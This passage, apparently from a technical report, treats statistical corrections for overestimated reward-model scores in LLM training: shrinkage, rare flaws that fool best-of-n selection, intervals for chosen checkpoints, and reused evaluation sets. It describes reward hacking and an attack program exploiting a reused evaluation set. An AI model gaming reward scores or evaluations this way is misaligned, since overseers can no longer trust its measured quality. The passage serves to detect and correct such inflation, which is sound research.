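| Other half of the data, same base | Also the luck of the sample | Errors from the labellers and the base stay hidden |
| Other half of the data, another base | Also errors from the base | The bases may lean towards different values |
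| Other people's labels, another base | Also errors from the labellers | The two groups may disagree about what is good |

Matching responses by training score removes some of the disagreement between the two models from the excess gap. If they already disagree about equally high-scoring responses from the reference policy, that disagreement counts as selection bias. But if training makes answers briefer than the reference policy's answers at the same training score, a held-out model that values detail will still produce an excess gap, and we can't tell from the scores whether the brevity is a flaw.

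A developer who can afford it should therefore use more than one second model and change one thing at a time. The first should have the same base but be trained on the other half of the data, which makes a gap easiest to interpret. The next should be trained on that same half but have a different base. In the largest summary models above, changing the pretraining seed raised the gap from 0.25 to 0.53. The labels hadn't changed, so a difference between labellers can't explain the increase. Changing the labels can expose the most mistakes, but the results are the hardest to interpret, so it should come last. If a gap appears only then, someone has to read the responses on which the two models disagree, as with the yogurt question, and decide which model is right.

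## How much can shrinkage correct?

A second reward model can show that a score is too high. Shrinkage is a statistical method for estimating what the score should have been. It pulls an extreme estimate towards the average by the share of the variance that is noise. If its assumptions hold, it removes the winner's curse completely. For reward models, it can predict the held-out score of a best-of-n policy, but it can't recover true reward when the two models share errors. It can also fail badly when a few responses have large errors.

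### Correcting a single score

The formula given earlier for regression to the mean also works when some estimates are noisier than others. If true values are normally distributed around an average m with variance τ², and the estimate x_i of option i adds normal noise with variance σ_i², the expected true value is

corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ_i²)] × (x_i − m)

The fraction in square brackets is the option's own reliability. If m is 0 and τ² is 1, an option that scores 3.0 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5. An option that scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.0, so it becomes the better choice. If all the options are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps their order and changes only the value reported for the winner.

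*Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (Kessler, 2024) applies this formula to product tests at Amazon and gives a short proof that the corrected estimate stays unbiased after selection. The corrected estimate is by definition the average true value given the data, so its expected error is zero for every possible dataset. Because selection depends only on the data, the expected error is still zero when averaged over only the datasets in which an option won.

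Efron used this property in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) to argue that an average of this kind, called a posterior mean, needs no further correction for selection. In *Notes. Week 5*, lecture slides on selective inference, García Rasines calls immunity to selection the traditional Bayesian view but adds that the matter is "not so clear-cut".

One reason for doubt is that the proof requires the right prior, which is the distribution of true values before anyone sees the scores, and the right distribution of noise. If the true reliability is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 0.75, a score of 2.50 shrinks to 1.87 instead of 1.25. The leftover bias is the error in the reliability times the score's distance from the average, so it is largest for the winners.

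### Learning the prior from the scores

Analysts rarely know the prior, but they can estimate it from many scores at once, an approach called empirical Bayes. The best-known example is the James–Stein estimator. For k scores (at least four) with average x̄ and a known noise variance σ², it is

x̄ + [1 − (k − 3)σ² / S] × (x_i − x̄)

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from x̄. If 16 scores have a noise variance of 1 and S is 30, the factor is 1 − 13/30, or 0.57. A score 2.5 points above the average shrinks to 1.4 points above it.

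Charles Stein proved in 1955 that the usual estimates can be improved on when there are more than two of them, a result that shocked statisticians, according to Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. The estimator that James and Stein published in 1961 has a lower expected total squared error than the usual estimates, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tried this kind of estimator on baseball averages, disease rates and the results of a computer simulation. In each case, its squared error was less than half that of the usual estimates.

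The guarantee covers the total error across all options, so shrinkage can still make the winner's estimate worse. Suppose one of 16 options is worth 5, the other 15 are worth 0, and the noise variance is 1. The best option's raw score is about 5 on average, but its James–Stein estimate is only about 3.4. The other 15 estimates improve enough to offset this error.

### Tweedie's formula

James–Stein shrinks every score by the same fraction. Tweedie's formula lets the fraction vary. Write f(x) for the density of all the observed scores, which is roughly the height of their histogram at x. If the noise is normal with variance σ², then

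expected true value at score x = x + σ² × (d/dx) log f(x)

The formula follows from writing f as the normal noise curve averaged over the prior. Differentiating the normal curve with respect to x multiplies it by (true value − x)/σ², so the slope of f at x equals f(x) times the average of (true value − x)/σ² among options with score x. Dividing by f(x) and rearranging gives the formula. It doesn't contain the prior, so an analyst needs only the noise variance and a smooth fit to the histogram.

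The histogram usually slopes down in the upper tail, so the correction there is negative. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the same answer as the one for a normal prior.

Efron's *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies the formula to a study that compared gene activity in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. The largest result was 5.29 standard deviations of the noise, and the formula reduced it to 4.09.

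The formula is least reliable for the winners, because few scores lie in the tail and the slope there is hard to estimate. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) adds that a fitted curve might not correspond to any prior. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, no prior can produce a cluster of scores narrower than that. Methods that guarantee a valid prior still differ in how they treat its tails, which changes the estimates.

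### Predicting the held-out score

The matched-score benchmark is also a form of shrinkage. Developers can use it without knowing the noise's variance or shape, because the held-out scores of reference responses show how much to correct each training score. The simplest version subtracts each prompt's average from both models' scores and fits one line to the results from all prompts.

When both models' scores have the same spread, the slope of the line is the reliability. If the reliability is 0.75, the slope estimated from 16 responses to one prompt has a standard error of nearly 0.2, which is too large to be useful. Pooling 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.005 if the same line fits them all. Developers can check whether it does by fitting easy and hard prompts separately.

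For best-of-n, the prediction should match the held-out score to within sampling error if the fitted line or curve has the right shape. With reinforcement learning, the prediction does not include any excess gap.

This correction predicts only the held-out score. Using the same slope to predict true reward would be the wrong-prior mistake described above, because error shared by the reward models contributes to the slope as if it were real quality.

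### A rare flaw

Even without shared error, a linear correction can be very misleading. Suppose true quality has a standard normal distribution and 1% of responses, regardless of their quality, have a flaw that adds 5 points to the training score. The training score has no other error, and for now the held-out model measures quality perfectly.

A response with a training score of 4 could be an unflawed response of quality 4 or a flawed one of quality −1. Only about one unflawed response in 30,000 is as good as 4, whereas quality near −1 is common. Writing φ for the standard normal density, the chance that a response with score t is flawed is

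0.01 φ(t − 5) / [0.99 φ(t) + 0.01 φ(t − 5)]

and its expected quality is t minus 5 times that chance.

| Training score | Chance of the flaw | Expected true quality | Prediction from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 | 60% | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 95% | −0.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The line in the last column is the best fit to the whole population of reference responses, with a slope of 0.80. It fits most responses acceptably but is wrong by almost 4 points at a score of 4. A line fitted to a small sample can be worse, because the sample may contain no flawed responses. This happens in 61% of samples of 50, and the fitted line then has a slope of exactly 1 and predicts a quality of 4.0 at a score of 4.

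Best-of-16 draws at least one flawed response 15% of the time, and best-of-256 does so 92% of the time. Best-of-n selection nearly always picks a flawed response when one is present.

| | Average training score | Prediction from the line | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Best-of-256 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Correcting by a fixed fraction works fairly well at n = 16. At n = 256, it predicts a large improvement over n = 16, but quality has actually fallen by more than a third.

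Tweedie's formula also fails here, because it assumes normal noise. The flawed responses form a bump in the histogram around a score of 5, so the density is rising at 4. With the error's actual variance of about 0.25, the formula raises a score of 4 to 4.2, as if the bump were a cluster of excellent responses.

A flexible curve fitted to both models' scores would reveal the problem. Of 16,000 reference responses, about 150 would score above 3.5 on the training model but average only about 0.2 on the held-out model. So developers should plot the held-out averages for the highest training scores before relying on a straight-line fit. But if the held-out model also overrates the flaw by 5 points, the two scores agree perfectly, the slope is 1, and more samples won't help.

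On the true curve, expected quality peaks at about 2.6 when the training score is 2.8, so the best choice is a response scoring near 2.8 rather than the highest-scoring one. Other information about a response can help more, since a score of 3.5 alone can't separate the flawed responses from the excellent ones. Yu and colleagues' penalty for unusual responses uses such information. It raised the accuracy of best-of-512 from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

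*Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends the formula so that the correction can depend on other features of each case. The extended formula still would not correct for the flaw, even if developers could identify it, because it assumes that errors average zero. It would pull the scores of flawed responses towards their average score of 5 instead of their average quality of 0.

### When large errors are common enough

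*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that, as the score threshold keeps rising, the average true quality of responses above it can return to the average of unselected responses. The proof assumes that the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. The error must also be heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense than the usual definition, which is that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Under these assumptions, an extremely high score almost always comes from one huge error, so it carries no information about quality. The correct shrinkage at such scores is complete, whereas linear shrinkage would keep a fixed fraction of the score.

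The paper also proves that average quality above the threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises, if quality has no upper limit and the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential. This result again requires independence between error and quality, which reward models seem to violate in practice, according to the paper.

The second theorem's guarantee concerns the limit, so it doesn't rule out a large loss of quality at values of n that developers actually use. In the rare-flaw example, the error is independent of quality and never exceeds 5 points. Quality therefore rises eventually, because a large enough sample contains many flawed responses and the best of them are good. But best-of-n needs about 25,600 draws to reach an average quality of 2.8, which would have taken 256 draws without the flaw.

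The paper tests which case applies to real reward models by using Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, as did a smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. In a search for token sequences that Starling would score very highly, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text. Llama was so unlikely to write that sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama, while its average score would rise by about 0.02.

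These results suggest that the errors have light tails, but they can't exclude rare flaws. If one response in 100,000 had a flaw, a sample of 16,000 would probably contain none, while best-of-60,000 would draw at least one 45% of the time.

### The record in online experiments

Companies that test product changes on random groups of users face the same problem when they add up the estimated benefits of the changes they launched. In *Winner's Curse*, Kessler builds on Lee and Shen (2018) to give a formula for the bias, which shows how much it depends on the size of the true effect. Suppose a company launches a change when its estimated effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Among launched changes, those with a true effect of 1 standard error will have an average estimate of about 2.5, and those with a true effect of 3 will average about 3.3.

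Running more tests doesn't make these errors cancel, because the estimates for launched changes are too high on average. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that this bias can persist even with infinitely many experiments, and that it can make launch rules built on spurious correlations look good on past tests.

Kessler simulated tests like Amazon's to see what a wrong prior does. Shrinkage reduced the bias when the true effects had heavier tails than the assumed normal distribution or when the assumed spread was moderately wrong. It did worse than the raw estimates only when the true effects' standard deviation was more than twice the assumed one. For tests that Amazon ran in 2023, shrinkage lowered the estimated total benefit of launches by nearly 60%. It also halved one product group's share of the total and raised another's by about 40%. Nobody knows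 the true benefit, so these results show how much the correction matters but not whether it was right.

Berman and colleagues also ran simulations, in which they knew the true values. One set was modelled on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform where most changes had no effect. For that set, they recommend using the uncorrected estimates to choose an option, cross-fitting for the least biased estimate of the chosen option, and shrinkage for the lowest squared error.

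With only two options, the data provide little information about the prior. Berman and colleagues' method subtracts both noise variances from the squared difference between the averages and takes half the result as the prior variance. If each average has a standard error of 1 and they differ by 1.2, the result is negative, so the method sets the prior variance to zero and gives both options the same value. If they differ by 3, each keeps 78% of its distance from the overall average.

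The noise in these experiments is also easier to correct than a reward model's error. Averaging over thousands of users makes the noise nearly normally distributed, and analysts can calculate its size, whereas a reward model's errors need not be normally distributed.

### The record in genetics

Genetics offers a better test, because researchers can repeat the measurement on new people. In a genome-wide association study, researchers check millions of DNA variants for a link with a trait such as height and report those that pass a strict threshold. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, randomly split about 333,000 people from UK Biobank, a large health database, into two halves. For body mass index (BMI), height and type 2 diabetes, they corrected the estimates from one half and checked them against the other,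 then swapped the halves.

The table gives the estimated mean squared error, in units of 0.00001, for variants that passed the usual threshold. Conditional likelihood corrects each variant separately, using only the fact that it passed. Empirical Bayes here is Tweedie's formula with a restriction on the shape of the tail. The bootstrap adds simulated noise to every estimate, ranks the variants again and measures how far the top ones overshoot.

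| Discovery half | No correction | Conditional likelihood | Empirical Bayes | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI, first | 65 | 167 | 36 | 33 |
| BMI, second | 148 | 162 | 58 | 57 |
| Height, first | 142 | 457 | 109 | 111 |
| Height, second | 206 | 408 | 146 | 148 |
| Diabetes, first | 641 | 811 | 2,354 | 1,964 |
| Diabetes, second | 358 | 217 | 371 | −40 |

(An entry can be negative because the calculation subtracts the estimated noise in the second half.)

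For BMI and height, empirical Bayes and the bootstrap reduced the squared error by about 40% on average. Conditional likelihood increased it, mainly by overcorrecting variants that had barely passed the threshold. At a looser threshold, every method reduced the error on all six datasets, and empirical Bayes and the bootstrap reduced it by 65% to 70% on average.

On the first diabetes dataset, the corrections made the estimates much worse. Only 31 variants had passed the threshold, and 29 of them had larger effects in the second half, so shrinking their estimates moved them further from the second-half values. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, which makes the estimates for those variants rise and fall together. After Forde and colleagues removed such near-duplicates, only two variants remained. They advise having at least 30 independent signals before applying empirical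 Bayes or the bootstrap.

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out that Efron's version of Tweedie's formula assumes independent estimates. In the genetic data, groups of related variants formed clusters in the tail, and automatic fitting could treat them as real peaks in the distribution. The original version of the method sometimes did not lower the estimates at all. The bump of flawed responses distorts the formula's correction in the same way.

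The genetic test has the same limitation as a held-out reward model. Both halves had the same measurements and the same kinds of participant, so an error common to both would have looked like a successful replication.

The advice about independent signals also applies to reward models. If 150 high-scoring reference responses all contain the same flaw, they show how one held-out model scores that flaw, and another might score it quite differently. Developers should therefore read the highest-scoring responses and count how many kinds there are before relying on the top end of a fitted curve.

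## How should a checkpoint chosen by its held-out score be reported?

Developers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and they often repeat the run with different KL penalties and random seeds. If they score all these checkpoints with the held-out reward model and keep the best, they add a second round of selection on a noisy score. The winner's score is no longer held out, and it will tend to be too high, like the training score of a best-of-n response.

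The simplest remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint again on prompts that weren't used to choose it. If new prompts are scarce, a statistical method can correct the original score instead. Neither remedy corrects the held-out model's own mistakes, and selection also favours checkpoints that the model mistakenly scores too high.

### Two errors that selection inflates

Suppose a team scores checkpoint k on n prompts with the held-out model. Its average gain over the reference policy is

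measured gain = R_k + B_k + ε_k

R_k is the checkpoint's true gain. B_k is the held-out model's average error on the checkpoint's responses, over every prompt the team might have used. ε_k is the sampling error from the particular prompts and responses used. With n prompts, the standard deviation of ε_k is proportional to 1/√n, so adding prompts tends to make ε_k smaller, but it doesn't change B_k.

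Imagine ten policies from ten training runs. Their true gains have a standard deviation of 0.10, and so do the held-out model's errors on them. Scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, so 400 prompts give ε_k a standard deviation of 0.05. If all three parts are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring policy leads the average policy by these amounts:

| Part of the winner's lead | 400 prompts | 40,000 prompts |
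|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Held-out model's error | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Luck of the prompts | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts removes the luck from the chosen checkpoint's score. The held-out model's error in that score grows slightly, because with less noise the choice depends more on everything else in the score, including that error.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score also makes the policy appear to hack less than it does. Δe_H, the policy's gain in the held-out model's split-specific error, averages zero only when nobody uses that model to build or choose the policy. Choosing by held-out score makes Δe_H positive on average, which shrinks the gap.

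### Early stopping

Developers who stop training when the held-out score stops rising, as Renz and colleagues recommended for molecules, are also choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score, but within a single run. They usually return the checkpoint with the highest score so far, so its score is inflated.

If the team scores every checkpoint on the same prompts, the inflation is smaller than the number of checkpoints suggests, because the errors are correlated. If twenty equally good checkpoints had independent errors of 0.05, the top score would be about 0.09 too high. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, it would be only 0.03 too high. Neighbouring checkpoints also write similar responses, so the held-out model's error should be similar for them. Policies from runs with different penalties can differ more.

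Using the same prompts also makes the stopping decision more reliable. Suppose the true held-out average is still rising by 0.02 per checkpoint. If the scores have independent errors of 0.05, the next score will be lower 39% of the time, so a team that stops at the first fall will often stop too soon. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the next score will be lower 19% of the time. A team can avoid selecting a checkpoint by its score if it fixes the stopping point in advance, for example at a KL divergence that worked in earlier runs.

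### An interval for the winner

For example, a team might score six checkpoints from one run, each on its own 400 prompts, with a standard error of 0.05 for each score. The measured gains are 0.10, 0.35, 0.60, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.25. For simplicity, this example assumes the team knows the reference policy's average almost exactly. The usual 95% interval for the fifth checkpoint is 1.30 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 1.20 to 1.40. That interval would be right if the team had picked the checkpoint before seeing any scores.

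Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, derive intervals that allow for the choice. Their conditional interval starts from the fact that the fifth checkpoint could have won only with a score above 1.25. If its true held-out average is μ, the chance that it scores at least 1.30, given that it won, is

Φ((μ − 1.30)/0.05) / Φ((μ − 1.25)/0.05)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The lower limit is the μ that makes this chance 2.5%, and the upper limit is the μ that makes it 97.5%. Solving for both gives an interval from 1.10 to 1.40. Setting the chance to 50% gives an estimate of 1.28, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.

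Near-ties make this interval very wide. If the runner-up had scored 1.29, the lower limit would fall from 1.10 to 0.38. A winner that barely beats the runner-up looks like a worse checkpoint that got lucky, and the data barely constrain how much worse it is. The interval's average length over repeated samples is infinite.

A simpler method, called projection, widens the intervals for all six checkpoints until they are all correct at once 95% of the time. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.63, and the winner's interval becomes 1.17 to 1.43. This interval is valid whichever checkpoint wins, but it stays this wide even when one checkpoint is far ahead.

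The hybrid interval combines the two methods:

1. Compute a 99.5% projection interval, which here runs from 1.13 to 1.47.
2. Compute the conditional interval under the further condition that the true value lies inside the projection interval.
3. Raise the confidence level in step 2 from 95% to about 95.5%, to allow for the 0.5% chance that the projection interval is wrong.

The resulting interval is 1.14 to 1.40. If the runner-up's score is 1.29, the interval is 1.13 to 1.38. The lower end falls only slightly because the projection interval limits how far it can fall.

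In return, the hybrid interval gives up the conditional interval's guarantee of containing the true value 95% of the time among the cases in which a particular checkpoint wins. It still contains the true value at least 95% of the time over all cases, but it can do so less often in the cases where a checkpoint that rarely wins comes first. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default, and it suits a team that will report whichever checkpoint wins. A team that would publish only if one particular KL penalty won should use the conditional interval.

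### Ignoring the checkpoints that could not have won

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) uses a different method, the zoom correction. The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to allow for six candidates with unknown correlations, divides the 5% error rate equally among them. This wastes part of the error rate on the first three checkpoints, which were never likely to be selected.

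Let S(r) be the chance that a normal error is larger than r standard errors in either direction, and let Δ_j be the number of standard errors by which checkpoint j trails the winner. The lower end of the zoom interval is r standard errors below the winner's score, where r solves

0.05 = sum over all j of S(max{r, (Δ_j − r)/3})

In the example, the values of Δ_j are 24, 19, 14, 2, 0 and 1. The last three checkpoints each contribute S(r), and the first three together contribute only about 0.0001. The equation is therefore almost the same as a Bonferroni correction for three candidates, and r is 2.39 instead of the 2.64 required for all six. The upper end uses (Δ_j + r)/3 in place of (Δ_j − r)/3 and also gives 2.39. The resulting interval is 1.18 to 1.42.

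| Method | Runner-up at 1.25 | Runner-up at 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.20 to 1.40 | 1.20 to 1.40 |
| Conditional | 1.10 to 1.40 | 0.38 to 1.37 |
| Projection | 1.17 to 1.43 | 1.17 to 1.43 |
| Hybrid | 1.14 to 1.40 | 1.13 to 1.38 |
| Zoom | 1.18 to 1.42 | 1.18 to 1.42 |

This version of the zoom correction works for any correlation between the candidates' errors, so it also covers checkpoints scored on the same prompts. The conditional and hybrid methods require the correlations, which a team can estimate from the prompt-by-prompt scores.

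The same calculation identifies the checkpoints that might truly have the highest held-out average, which are those within 2r standard errors of the top score. Here, those are the last three. The team could reasonably choose the one with the smallest KL divergence. If that is the checkpoint that scored 1.20, Zrnic and Fithian's formula for near-winners gives an interval from 0.98 to 1.32, which is valid even though the team chose the checkpoint after looking at the scores.

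In Zrnic and Fithian's experiments, the hybrid method was typically the most precise when the errors were normal with known correlations, and zoom was often close. The hybrid did worse when there were many clearly inferior candidates, as there would be in a run with many early checkpoints. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) also found that the hybrid performed very well in simulations. Zrnic and Fithian suggest replacing the hybrid's first step with a zoom interval, which should improve the method.

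### What the corrections do to real data

An earlier version of the paper by Andrews and colleagues analyses an experiment in which a charity tested 36 fundraising offers against a standard letter. The best offer raised $1.52 per person contacted, and the next best raised $1.51.

| Method | 95% interval for the best offer |
|---|---|
| No correction | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Projection | $0.40 to $2.63 |
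| Conditional | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.19 to $1.47 |

An average donation can't be negative, so most of the conditional interval consists of impossible values. The hybrid estimate was $0.20, which is below the lower end of the uncorrected interval.

A correction can also show that the winner's curse did not cause a disappointing result. In a trial of job training at 13 American sites, the program in San Jose raised participants' earnings over two years by more than $6,500. When the government tried to copy it at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues found that San Jose's lead was so large that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The winner's curse therefore could not explain the failed replication, although this conclusion relies on standard errors that they had to reconstruct from other published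 results.

If a checkpoint's score on new prompts falls far below the corrected interval, the prompts may be of a different kind, or something in the evaluation may have changed.

### Fresh prompts are usually the better choice

A team can avoid these calculations by splitting the prompts, choosing a checkpoint on one half and reporting its score on the other with an ordinary interval. But choosing with less data can lead to a worse choice. In simulations based on the 13 sites of a job-training trial, choosing with half the data lowered the true benefit of the chosen program by $514 on average, or more than 26%.

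Reward model evaluations rarely have this problem, because new prompts are easy to get. A team can choose a checkpoint using all 400 prompts and then score it on 400 new ones, which gives an interval of about ±0.10 around the new score. Only the chosen checkpoint needs rescoring, along with the reference policy if its average isn't already known precisely.

The corrected intervals are useful when new prompts are hard to get, for example in a specialized medical setting, or when each prompt starts a long and expensive task. Outsiders can also apply them to published scores without access to the checkpoints.

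### Using the same prompts again and again

The intervals above assume one choice from a fixed list. In practice, developers look at the scores, change the penalty or the data, train again and evaluate on the same prompts. The prompts then influence which policies the developers train as well as which one they choose.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout for this situation. The analyst can examine a working set freely but can query a reserve set only through a program. For each question, the program compares the averages on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the working-set average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the reserve set. If they differ by more, it returns the reserve-set average plus noise. The analyst can ask a very large number of questions, but only a limited number can reveal a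 large difference before the reserve set is used up.

For checkpoints, the two sets would be two samples of prompts scored by the same held-out model. With a threshold of 0.05, the program would usually report 1.30 for a checkpoint that averages 1.30 on the working prompts and 1.28 on the reserve prompts. If the reserve average were 1.15, it would return roughly 1.15. Putting training-reward scores in the working set would be a mistake because they can differ from held-out scores on any prompts, so the program would keep detecting differences unrelated to reusing the prompts.

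How much can repeated use inflate a score? Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, use a standard bound. If scores lie in a range of width W and there are N possible policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy's average on n prompts is within

W × √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of its average over all prompts. Take win rates, so that W is 1, with 400 prompts and δ = 0.05. For 40 policies trained without looking at these prompts, the bound is 9.6 percentage points.

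Now suppose the team trains four policies in each of ten rounds and bases each round on the previous winner. It still trains only 40 policies, but N has to count every policy it could have reached, which is more than a million. The bound rises to 15 points, but this is a worst case, and the actual inflation will usually be much smaller.

Mittal and Gupta also tested a program that attacked a reused set of puzzles while seeing only average scores. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24 units of prediction loss, about twice the theoretical limit of 1.64 for a set the attacker can't exploit. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials. Four defences kept the excess below that limit: drawing a fresh subset of puzzles for each query, rounding the scores, releasing a score only once, and publishing a new best score only when it beats the old one by a clear margin. Developers who repeatedly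 tune a policy can exploit the same feedback by accident.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of inflation directly. They had Qwen language models improve the instructions that guide their own answers. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop scored them on a small selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The loop reused the same selection set for up to 20 rounds, while Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 other questions. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages, and solving school mathematics problems.

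Their model splits the measured improvement of candidate k into three parts:

measured improvement = Δ_k + c + η_k

Here Δ_k is the true improvement, c is an error common to all four candidates because they face the same questions and the same current version, and η_k is the candidate's own error. If the true improvements have standard deviation s and the candidates' own errors have standard deviation e, the expected overstatement for the best of K candidates on a fresh selection set is

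(1 − λ) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where λ = s² / (s² + e²)

and κ is the expected highest of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for K = 4. This is the earlier formula for the winner's curse, applied only to the errors that differ between candidates. With s equal to 7 percentage points, which is typical of their data, and e equal to 6.1 points for 16 questions, the overstatement is about 4.2 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.5 points and the overstatement to about 0.3.

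Keeping a candidate only if its measured improvement is positive adds more bias, especially when most candidates are harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new instructions were real improvements. For candidates kept in the first round, the overstatement with 16 questions averaged 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. The agreement held only on average. The overstatement was 12.9 points for the bank messages, where the prediction was 7.0, and 1.9 points for one question-classification setting, where the prediction was 5.9.

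Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with a plan fixed in advance. At the end of the loops, the score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions for classifying questions, but not for mathematics. Loops that chose on half of the selection set and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points lower than loops that kept the best scorer, a difference small enough to be chance.

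The current version's score was already too high, so a later candidate had to be better or luckier to replace it, and the inflation did not simply add up from round to round. With 16 questions, later replacements overstated their improvement by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for a fresh selection set. A training run that keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint so far could similarly hold on to a lucky one after better ones have appeared.

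GEPA, an existing tool for optimizing instructions, gave similarly optimistic scores. When Hu and Tang restarted it from its own best result with 16 validation questions, it reported improvements of 25 points on both classification tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Shrinking the score or measuring it again

Shrinkage worked well for choices within a single round. This correction multiplies each winner's advantage over the round's average by an estimate of λ. With 16 questions, it brought the winners' mean within 0.6 points of the held-out value, compared with 5.0 points without it. The estimate of λ used only scores that a loop already has.

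The total gain over a whole loop was harder to correct. The table gives, in percentage points, the average error and the typical size of the error (the root mean square) for three ways to report it.

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | +10.8, 15.5 | +6.1, 9.0 | +1.8, 4.7 |
| The same, after shrinkage | +0.7, 10.7 | −0.7, 7.6 | −1.4, 5.3 |
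| 64 fresh questions | 0.0, 5.7 | −0.1, 6.3 | 0.0, 6.7 |

With 16 selection questions, shrinkage removed nearly all the bias on average, but it left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. It can't remove the common error c, which raises or lowers every candidate's score together.

Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop used. But a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as much as the average true gain in the loops with 16 questions. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

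The last column shows that an unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. With 256 selection questions, the selection score was typically off by 4.7 points, while the score on 64 fresh questions was typically off by 6.7. The fresh set should therefore be about as large as the set used to choose the checkpoint.

The 13 to 20 points should not be applied to reward models, because a set of 16 right-or-wrong questions is very noisy and a team with a reward model can easily score hundreds of prompts.

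### What fresh prompts leave uncorrected

Hu and Tang's study scored answers by whether they were correct, so its fresh questions measured real accuracy. But if a held-out reward model scores the responses to fresh prompts, the results show only how highly that model scores them.

The corrected intervals have the same limit because they all assume that each candidate's score is unbiased before selection. Zrnic and Fithian estimate the mean of each candidate's score, which for a checkpoint is R_k + B_k, the true gain plus the held-out model's error. If the held-out model overrates the winning checkpoint by 0.25, the checkpoint's true gain is 1.05, and no interval in the first column of the checkpoint table contains it.

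A third reward model can remove part of this error. If it is trained on comparisons that neither of the other models used, and nobody uses it to choose a checkpoint, its split-specific error is unrelated to the choice. It does not remove errors that all three models share.

Training a third model also leaves fewer comparisons for the other two. If split-specific variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, as in the earlier example, training on a third of the comparisons instead of half would lower the true gain from best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.18. That loss is easier to justify when a team is choosing among many different runs than among neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

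A useful report would give the number of checkpoints, penalties and seeds the team compared, and whether the team had used the same prompts in earlier rounds. It would also give the chosen checkpoint's score on the selection prompts and on fresh ones, each with a standard error, and name the reward model that produced each score.

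## How many human judgements would check the held-out score?

A few hundred human judgements are enough to reveal a large error in a held-out score. Distinguishing a policy that wins 55% of comparisons from one that wins 50% takes about 780 judgements. The held-out model can reduce that number, but only slightly at the accuracy typical of reward models.

To check the held-out score, people have to judge the optimized policy's responses. Comparing two reward models can't reveal an error they share, and human labels on the reference policy's responses show only how accurate the held-out model is on those responses. The held-out model may be much less accurate on the responses produced by optimization.

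### Correcting the average

Suppose a team wants to know how often people would prefer the optimized policy's response to the reference policy's.

1. Have both policies answer 10,000 prompts, and record which response the held-out model scores higher.
2. Choose 400 of the prompts at random and have people compare the two responses without seeing the scores.
3. On those 400 prompts, subtract the held-out model's win rate from the human one.
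4. Add this difference to the held-out win rate on all 10,000 prompts.

Suppose the optimized policy's held-out win rate is 62% on all the prompts and 61% on the 400 that people also judged. If people prefer its response 54% of the time on those 400, the correction is 54 − 61 = −7 points, and the corrected estimate for all the prompts is 62 − 7 = 55%.

Write f for the held-out prediction and Y for the human judgement, each equal to 1 if the optimized policy's response wins and 0 if it loses. Then

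estimate = average of f over all prompts + average of (Y − f) over the labelled prompts

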